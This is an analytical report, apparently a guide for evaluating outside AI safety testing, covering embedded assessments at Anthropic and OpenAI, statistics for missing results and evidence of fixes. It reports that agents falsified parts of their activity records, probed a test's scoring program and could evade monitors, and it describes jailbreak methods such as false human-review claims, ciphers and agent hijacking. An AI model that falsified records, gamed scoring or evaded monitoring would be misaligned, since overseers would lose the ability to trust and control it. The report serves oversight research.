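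| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government in the worst cases |

They want the developer to give assessors any further access they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the assessors. Assessors would keep control of the report, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The developer would then publish which recommendations it will follow and report on its progress.

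The plan focuses on how companies use AI internally. Charnock and colleagues leave out pre-release tests of the finished model because these typically need only remote access. But embedded assessors could see changes during training that a pre-release tester would miss. During one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may also learn to stop writing this down, which could make the finished version look safer than an earlier checkpoint.

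Developers have some good reasons to hesitate, since assessors may overhear trade secrets or take what they learn to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing this risk with company-owned devices, supervision and waiting periods before assessors can join a rival. They argue that with strict enough rules, assessors could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

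Legal risk is harder to remove. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also demand an assessor's notes. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A developer facing such a lawsuit might well worry that an assessment would create new evidence. Under a voluntary system, a company can avoid this risk by refusing assessors, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage participation.

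One of their possible remedies, an exit clause, would make an evaluator's work harder. It would let the developer withdraw before the findings come out, so the public might learn only that a review took place. The clause could attract more developers, but the published reports would then be mostly the ones developers liked. The final recommendations don't include it.

Assessments also take up staff time on both sides. Developers have to vet and supervise the assessors, and live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt other work. Few organisations are qualified to do assessments, so those that are may have to move staff from pre-release testing. When a developer announces an embedded assessment, an evaluator should therefore check whether the developer's pre-release testing coverage fell in the same period.

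Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks. They base this judgement on a couple of short pilots and comparisons with other industries, and do not try to measure the benefits or the drawbacks. The comparisons are also better evidence of what inspectors do than of why companies admit them. The law gives American slaughterhouses and nuclear plants no choice, as with the factories in Gujarat. It forbids slaughtering animals for food without a federal inspector present, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant.

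### What the pilots found

The first pilot was METR's March 2026 examination of Anthropic's agent monitoring. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system. They found that it missed some kinds of agent activity altogether and that simple attacks could reliably mislead the monitors. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that the access mattered. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

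However, the pilot was narrow. METR's published account does not mention testing whether staff review alarms in time to prevent harm, and it describes no formal process for handling a concern that Anthropic had declined to fix. The findings support the conclusion that parts of the monitoring had gaps in March. They are much weaker evidence about the whole system or its current state, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

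The Hugging Face investigation was a harder test of access, because OpenAI had a serious incident to explain. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research originally had two days on site. After they raised questions and identified limitations in earlier versions of their report, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, for six days in total. It also answered questions about how it had compiled the data. But the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

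The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. They estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. They did not have infrastructure data, which was a significant limitation because it might have given them a second record to compare with the transcripts.

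The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators themselves.

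The investigation still produced a substantial finding, that the agents were largely trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. An evaluator can put a fair amount of trust in what the surviving records show, but should put much less in any claim that something did not happen, because evidence of it could be in the missing tenth of the records. OpenAI could also redact almost any non-public information, though the report discusses how significant the redactions were.

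METR and Redwood ran another pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, this time on the company's monitoring. According to CNA, each sent one researcher, who had escorted access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while only a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the testers could not independently disclose those redactions. The testers had direct access to internal code in this pilot but published less than after the Hugging Face investigation, so an evaluator should record access and publication rights separately.

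### What became of the companies' promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded assessors "ongoing access". OpenAI's Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". Both companies have since appointed assessors, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic first appointed Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with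 them as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. But Anthropic has three access levels, and METR is the only assessor at the highest. Testers at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, which weakens SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable findings.

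Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right about the scale, but six people with continuing access should learn much more than one person did in three weeks.

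OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the subject and an important limit of each assessment.

| Assessor | Subject | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what staff say without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
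| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo has the largest team of known size, with six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement. Transluce gets six weeks from early December, with access to a handful of models and some of their raw reasoning. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides any request for more access. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the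 OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is probably what most people expect an outside assessor to do. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalized the details.

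OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The programme may well satisfy the accord, whose wording on outside auditors is much weaker than Altman's pledge.

By late November the new OpenAI agreements had apparently not led to any published findings, and Transluce had not yet started. More had come out about Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio mentioned a recent outside report, probably from METR's November assessment, on how much the company was using AI to speed up model development. METR was also investigating Anthropic's security incidents.

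Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Someone evaluating these agreements could ask every embedded assessor for the same information. At Anthropic, they could then see whether METR's access still resembles an employee's when METR requests something the company would rather not share.

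## Draw conclusions when results are missing

Even after making all these checks, an evaluator will usually lack some of the results. What they can conclude from the results they have depends largely on why the others are missing.

Suppose a tester has run 40 tests under an agreement and published the results of 12, and nine of those 12 led the developer to change its model or safeguards. (These figures are invented, as are those in this section's other worked examples.) The evaluator wants to know what share of all 40 tests led to a change, leaving aside whether the test really caused it.

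### Missing by chance or because of the result

If a disk failure destroyed 28 reports, the surviving 12 are a random sample of the 40, and the share among them, 9/12 or 75%, is a fair estimate for all 40. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random". But if the developer blocked the reports whose advice it had ignored, 75% is much too high. The data are then "missing not at random", because whether a report is missing depends on its content. Collecting more of the reports that the developer was willing to publish wouldn't correct the estimate.

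Sometimes the gaps depend on something the evaluator can see. Suppose 20 of the tests concerned cyberattacks and 20 concerned biology. The tester published ten cyber reports, eight of which led to changes, but for security reasons it published only two biology reports, one of which led to a change. If the published reports are a random sample within each subject, the evaluator can estimate that 80% of the cyber tests and 50% of the biology tests led to changes, or 65% overall. Statisticians call this "missing at random", which is confusing because the gaps are random only within each subject. The 65% estimate is also uncertain, since half its weight comes from two biology reports.

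The evaluator can't tell from the 12 published reports why other results are missing, because those reports would look the same whether a disk failed or a developer vetoed publication. The evaluator needs evidence about who decided what to publish, and that evidence rarely supports assuming that results are missing by chance. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and all twelve got 0% for committing to let outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic has since given up the right to block METR's reports, but that covers one tester at one company.

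Results may also be missing because nobody had to produce them. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements from 1997. In 118 of them, firms did not have to report their monitoring results, and in 47 they did not have to monitor at all. If the 47 were among the 118, as seems likely, then 71 agreements required firms to collect data but not to report it. An evaluator could ask for the data firms should have collected under those 71 agreements, but firms under the other 47 may have collected none.

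### Bounds

An evaluator who doesn't know why results are missing can still work out the lowest and highest answers that fit the known data. These bounds take the place of a single estimate. The economist Charles Manski set out this approach in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003).

Let r be the share of tests that the tester published, c the share of published tests that led to a change, and u the unknown share of unpublished tests that did. The true share is

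r × c + (1 − r) × u

In the example, r is 0.3 and c is 0.75. If none of the 28 unpublished tests led to a change, u is 0 and the true share is 9/40, or 22.5%. If all of them did, u is 1 and the true share is 37/40, or 92.5%. The two limits are 70 percentage points apart because 70% of the tests are unpublished.

Unlike a margin of error, these bounds must contain the true share if the tester really carried out 40 tests and the evaluator has classified the 12 published ones correctly. The range is very wide, but a minister who announced that 95% of tests led to improvements would still be wrong, as would a critic who put the figure at 10%.

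An evaluator can narrow the range by making assumptions about the 28 unpublished tests.

| Assumption about the unpublished tests | Share of all tests that led to a change |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% to 92.5% |
| They led to a change no more often than published tests | 22.5% to 75% |
| They led to a change no more often than published tests, but at least half as often | 49% to 75% |
| They led to a change exactly as often as published tests | 75% |

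The assumption in the second row is plausible because developers usually like to advertise their improvements. But it could be wrong if the tester kept its most serious findings secret for security reasons, since a developer is especially likely to act on those. The disk-failure assumption in the last row reduces the range to a single number without any new information about the 28 tests. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because a conclusion becomes less believable the more an analyst assumes. An evaluator who publishes the whole table lets readers decide how much to assume.

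New data are better than assumptions, and even a small sample can narrow the range substantially if the evaluator picks it. Suppose the tester lets the evaluator read ten of the 28 unpublished reports in confidence, and the evaluator draws the ten at random. If three of them led to a change, the evaluator can be 95% confident that between three and 16 of the 28 did. The range for all 40 tests then shrinks to between 30% and 62.5%. Ten reports chosen by the developer would establish much less, because any number of the other 18 could have led to a change.

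Calculating bounds also requires knowing the total number of tests. If the tester had carried out 60 tests and published the same 12, the range would be 15% to 95%. NIST's count of "more than 40" evaluations therefore isn't quite enough to calculate bounds, and it doesn't show how many of the evaluations led to changes.

The same reasoning applies to transparency scores. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only four of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. The other nine may have tested without publishing the results, so from this count alone, the share of companies that tested before release could be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

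### Inferences from silence

The widest bounds come from assuming that an unpublished report could contain any result. If the developer chose not to publish the report, that choice is some evidence of what it contains.

Suppose each developer has a result that measures its model's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and everybody knows the result exists. The developer can publish the result or withhold it but cannot lie about it, publishing costs nothing, and the developer wants readers to think well of the model. If no developer published, readers would assume an average quality of 0.5, so every developer with a result above 0.5 would do better to publish. Readers would then expect an average of 0.25 from the developers that had not published, and those with results above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible result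 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) traces it to work by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980 and Paul Milgrom in 1981.

Companies do withhold results, and Dye (1985) offered an explanation in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that suits AI testing well. Readers may not know whether a result exists, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one that has none. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the analysis in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* and also concluded that disclosure would be only partial.

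The effect is easy to calculate in the example. Let p be the probability that the developer has a result. It will publish results above some threshold t and withhold those below it. A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent, so t equals the quality that readers expect from a silent developer. A silent developer has no result with a relative weight of 1 − p, and its expected quality is then 0.5. It is hiding a result below t with a relative weight of p × t, and its expected quality is then t/2. The weighted average is

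t = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

This rearranges to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Probability that a result exists (p) | Threshold, and expected quality given silence (t) | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Silence should lower a reader's opinion only slightly when p is 0.5, from 0.50 to 0.41, but by more than half when p is 0.9. People who publicly criticize a silent developer often assume without evidence that p is close to 1.

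The value t is still useful even if the developer behaves less cleverly than the model assumes. Kartik and colleagues show that if a developer publishes everything above some threshold, the expected quality given silence is lowest when that threshold is t. With p at 0.9, a silent developer that withholds everything below 0.5 has an expected quality of about 0.30, slightly above the 0.24 given by the formula. An evaluator can therefore treat 0.24 as a floor for the expected quality, though the developer's actual result may be lower.

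### Proof that a test took place

A public record that a test took place raises p, even if it contains no results. In the example, moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.24, so developers with results between those values would start to publish them, and those that stayed silent would look worse. Dye found the same pattern in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, using a model where some investors know whether a firm has received information. The more likely investors are to know this, the lower the threshold below which firms withhold the information.

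An agreement could therefore get some results published without requiring publication, by having the tester announce each completed test with the model's name and the date. This seems a smaller demand than publishing the findings. The British minister's refusal to say which models UK AISI was testing has the opposite effect, because it helps a developer with a bad result pass for one whose model nobody tested. CAISI's total of 40 evaluations is only a little better, because readers can tell from it that results exist but not which models they are for.

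When a test has been announced but no results have appeared, readers can draw a conclusion only if the announcement said that the test was finished. OpenAI announced Transluce's assessment in November 2026, but Transluce was not due to start until December, so the absence of results in November meant nothing. A withdrawal under an exit clause of the kind that Charnock and colleagues discussed would be more informative. If it became public, readers would have good reason to suspect an unfavourable result, though a developer might also withdraw over a lawsuit or a security problem.

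### Costs and bans

Unravelling also fails when publishing is expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that companies report less about risks than about capabilities partly because reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Suppose everybody knows that a result exists, but publishing it is as bad for the developer as losing 0.2 on the quality scale. The threshold for publishing is then 0.4, so a developer with a result of 0.39 stays silent, and readers who expect 0.2 from it underestimate it.

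Hiding a result can be costly too. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the American road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. When a second party, such as the tester, may also publish results, the developer's response depends on whether hiding or publishing is costly. If hiding is costly, the developer publishes more, because the tester's report would probably correct any flattering impression left by its silence. If publishing is costly, the developer publishes less, because it can avoid that cost and rely on the tester to correct an overly harsh impression. Letting a tester publish may therefore make a developer less open if the main obstacle is legal liability. The evaluator still gains the tester's report, but Kartik and colleagues show that the overall effect can be negative.

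Bans on publication weaken the inference more directly. Suppose a test has definitely produced a result, but there is a 50% chance that a legal ban unrelated to the result stops the developer from publishing it. Readers are then in the same position as when p was 0.5, and the expected quality given silence is 0.41 rather than close to zero. If a ban covers every result, readers learn nothing from silence and the expected quality stays at 0.5. The White House's instruction to CAISI reportedly covered every result, so the lack of a CAISI report from the summer of 2026 is no evidence against any particular model. A developer's own silence about the same test may still be informative, unless something also prevents it from publishing.

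A ban on publishing a report can depend on the result even when everyone acts in good faith. If officials classify only the reports that describe a working cyberattack, a missing report suggests a dangerous capability, and the published reports make models look safer than they are. An evaluator should find out whether officials decided to keep the report secret before or after they saw the result.

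A security reason may also explain only part of what is missing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers tests of whether people can bypass a model's safeguards, recommends publishing aggregate results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. If a developer withholds the overall score as well as the prompts, it needs another reason, and the evaluator can again draw inferences from the omission.

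### Estimating what two testers missed

Some results are missing because no tester found them. If two testers examined the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed.

Suppose Tester A finds 20 flaws and Tester B finds 15, and six flaws are on both lists. Together they have found 29.

| | Tester B found it | Tester B missed it |
|---|---|---|
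| **Tester A found it** | 6 | 14 |
| **Tester A missed it** | 9 | Unknown |

Tester B found six of Tester A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the model, its 15 flaws are 30% of the total, and the total is 50. In general, if the testers find n₁ and n₂ flaws with m in common, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The testers would then have missed 21 flaws. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software researchers adopted it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained in a program after inspection.

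With so few flaws in common, the estimate is very uncertain. If the testers shared five flaws rather than six, it would be 60, and with seven it would be 43. Somebody has to decide whether "reveals passwords" on one list and "reads private files" on the other describe the same flaw, and that decision alone could move the estimate by ten. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore recommend reporting a range. A common correction for small numbers, due to the statistician Douglas Chapman, is

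N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Chapman's version gives 47 here, with a 95% range of roughly 35 to 80. It also gives an answer when the testers found no flaws in common, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

The calculation assumes that the testers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Testers who use similar methods, such as starting from the same list of known attacks, are not independent and will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose this raises the overlap in the example from six to ten while the model really has 50 flaws. The estimate drops to 30. Since the testers have found 25 flaws between them, the evaluator would think they had missed only five, when they had actually missed 25.

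Differences in how hard flaws are to find can cause the same error even when the testers are independent. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. Tester A finds 18 obvious flaws and two obscure ones, and Tester B finds 13 obvious flaws and two obscure ones. By chance they would share about six, nearly all of them obvious. The counts are again 20, 15 and six, and the estimate is again 50, half the true number. An evaluator who sees only the counts can't distinguish this case from the original one.

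El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured these errors by simulation. They gave pairs of simulated inspectors a document with 30 defects and ran 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. With two skilled inspectors and only easy defects, Chapman's formula had a median error of zero. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard to find, the typical estimate for the same inspectors was 14, which is 53% too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used real inspection data, found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low.

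The method can still help with a yes-or-no decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of inspectors who have found 20 of a document's 30 defects. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, so the inspection looks 83% complete when it is 67% complete. If the organisation only wants to know whether inspectors have found at least 57% of the defects, the answer is yes with either figure. In the simulations, following Chapman's estimate led to better decisions than never inspecting again.

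The usual errors make the estimate of missed flaws too low, so an evaluator can put more weight on a high estimate than on a low one. If two testers with similar methods are estimated to have missed 21 flaws, the real number is probably at least that large. An estimate of two is less reliable, because the testers may just have looked in the same places.

The opposite error can occur when testers specialise. If Tester A looks mainly for cyber flaws and Tester B for biology flaws, they will find few of the same flaws, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. The same happens if the developer fixes the flaws Tester A found before Tester B starts. The evaluator should therefore compare only testers who had the same scope and the same checkpoint, and who made their lists before talking to each other.

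No AI testing agreement appears to require testers to keep separate lists of flaws, although some tests would suit this. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026. An evaluator could ask whether the two researchers kept separate records and, if so, which flaws appear in both. The nearest published uses are in language model research. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a related formula to estimate how much its sampling has not yet reached, and treats the estimate as a minimum.

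### The chance of meeting a new flaw

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate how likely a user is to meet a defect that testing has not found. Unlike a count of defects, this estimate gives more weight to a fault on the login page than to one in a menu that nobody opens. They use the share of reports that describe a defect nobody else reported. If 200 trial users each report a defect and eight of those defects appear only once, the estimate is 8/200, or 4%. Many one-off reports suggest that further testing would keep finding new defects.

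Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call this an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. The estimate was below the true value in 47% of the runs.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee. Its method addresses the problem of a developer checking the estimate after every test and stopping once it looks good. Each check is another chance to be misled by luck, so an ordinary 95% bound will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

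Li and colleagues solve this with an imaginary bet. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is at least 10%. Each session without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the chance is exactly 10%, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. A fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however often anyone checks. If the gambler reaches $20, the tester can reject the claim and stop. That would take 62 sessions in a row without a new failure. The full method combines many bet sizes and starting points, so that a run of early failures does not ruin the gambler.

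Li and colleagues tested the method on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version in which a cheaper AI judge labelled most sessions needed only 896 reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions. A tester with a few days of access might manage this for short automated tasks, but probably not for long ones that need expert review.

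The guarantee also applies only to the kind of use that the tester sampled. Testers can try some tasks more often and correct for it if they know how their mix of tasks differs from real use. Nobody knows this for attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users never try. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a new failure, because a developer that sorts failures into a few broad categories will soon stop finding new ones. An evaluator who sees such a bound in a system card should check whose use the sessions represented and who drew up the categories.

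## Judge what the testing changed

Even complete test results don't tell an evaluator whether the testing changed anything. The usual evidence for that is a list of flaws the developer fixed. For testing to deserve full credit for a fix, four statements should be true:

1. The tester found the flaw.
2. The developer did not already know about it.
3. The developer fixed it before release.
4. The developer would not have fixed it anyway, for example because its own staff would have found it a week later.

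A fix that meets these conditions is additional, meaning it would not have happened without the testing. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns something that did not happen.

Testing can make a difference even when the developer already knew about a flaw. Suppose a developer planned to repair a known flaw 60 days after launch, but the tester's report persuaded the developer to repair it before launch. The testing then spared the public 60 days of exposure to the flaw.

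Even a fix that testing clearly caused may not have depended on the agreement. A tester who finds a flaw in a public product through an ordinary account could have found it without the agreement. A list of fixes also leaves out any repairs the developer made because it expected a test.

### The fixes of 2025

The best-documented fixes appear in two posts of 12 September 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

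OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, they would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

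OpenAI called the flaws "novel", so it presumably did not know about them, and the speed of the repair suggests that CAISI's report prompted it. But the repair apparently came after release. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version. The episode is therefore good evidence that the collaboration was useful, but only weak evidence for testing before release, although the early access may have helped CAISI find the flaws later. Somebody else might have found the flaws too, because a popular product attracts many security researchers, though the attack needed a rare combination of skills.

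UK AISI's work for OpenAI is a better example of pre-release testing. Starting in May 2025, it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released that July, and GPT-5, released that August. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI wrote that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in enforcement and some to further training of its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. It didn't say how many led to each, so an evaluator shouldn't count a dozen reports as a dozen fixes. It also didn't date individual fixes, but the repeated rounds make it likely that some came before release.

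OpenAI had other people test its biological safeguards for more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, and some of them may have found the same flaws as UK AISI. Unlike an attacker, UK AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and work with the system that bans suspicious accounts switched off. Some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this help, so fixing them may have prevented few real attacks.

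Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), has similar gaps. It reports that government testers examined several versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models from jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. The testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed material could get it past the classifiers. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers, split dangerous text into harmless-looking pieces, and built a system that improved attacks automatically. Anthropic was still using that system's results to improve its safeguards when it published the post, so that fix was not yet complete.

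The largest change followed the discovery of a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic wrote that the discovery prompted it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards rather than patch that one weakness. If so, the testing had a substantial effect. But engineers often discuss a redesign long before anyone approves it, so an evaluator would want to see the planning documents from before the testers' report. Anthropic did not specify which institute found which flaw, what its own staff already knew, or which flaws came to light before deployment and which after.

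The testers' own accounts add little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements", but both it and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refer readers to the companies' posts for details. All the details come from the companies, though an evaluator who found all four documents might think that two companies and two governments had independently confirmed the fixes. Each party also has a reason to describe the work as a success, since the institutes need to justify their budgets and the companies want to show that voluntary cooperation works.

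A sealed list of known flaws would give future evaluators better evidence. Before a test, the developer would write down every flaw it knows about and when it plans to repair each one, then give the tester a cryptographic hash of the list so that nobody could edit it unnoticed.

Suppose the tester finds 12 flaws, five of which are on the list, and the developer fixes all 12 before launch. The seven unlisted flaws were new to the developer. If it had already planned to fix three of the listed flaws before launch, at most nine of the 12 fixes could have resulted from the testing. The developer might try to claim prior knowledge with vague entries such as "weaknesses in filtering", so the tester should be able to reject any entry that doesn't identify a particular flaw.

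### CAISI and the decisions over Mythos and Fable

Testing can also influence whether a model reaches the public. The export controls of June 2026 are the most prominent recent case, and CAISI appears to have played only a small part in them.

Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Controls imposed on 12 June required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

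The finding that led to this came from Amazon, so CAISI gets no credit for it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that an Amazon researcher had found a possible jailbreak in Fable and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI staff apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence and that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

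Transformer also pointed out that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that CAISI found flaws that nobody was willing or allowed to mention. Developers write the cards, some of CAISI's work is classified, and the White House had told CAISI that month to stop publishing its assessments. Still, OpenAI had been free to describe CAISI's findings in detail only nine months earlier.

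There is some evidence on the other side. During the talks to restore access, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, according to The Record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". When the controls ended on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so its tests may well have been part of that analysis.

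But Transformer reported that two other officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, had pushed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. If they would have succeeded regardless of what CAISI found, its approval changed nothing. If Lutnick was waiting for CAISI's results, a bad result could have kept Fable off the market for longer. An evaluator could start by checking whether the results arrived before the decision, because later results can't have caused it.

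CAISI also did this testing while the government was keeping Anthropic's best models off the market, so even if its tests clearly mattered here, that would be poor evidence that the voluntary agreement works.

It is also unclear how much the new classifier improved safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gave 99.9%. Both can be true, but out of 10,000 attempts, 100 would succeed at a 99% block rate and ten at 99.9%. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Every other model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, so an attacker whom Fable refused could have used another model. According to The Record, the security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that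 the technique was ordinary defensive work and not a way around the safeguards.

Accounts of these weeks also call for some caution because the government did not publish its letter to Anthropic. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that almost everything on the public record was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in the matter. He mentioned a single-source report that officials were also worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. If that concern was the real reason for the first decision, no test of Fable's safeguards would have made much difference.

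CAISI had a similarly small role in the decision to delay and then approve GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. The two decisions suggest that an evaluator should not assume a tester influences release decisions just because it is part of the government that makes them. Both came from one chaotic month, however, so they don't establish that CAISI's tests never matter.

### What older programmes achieved

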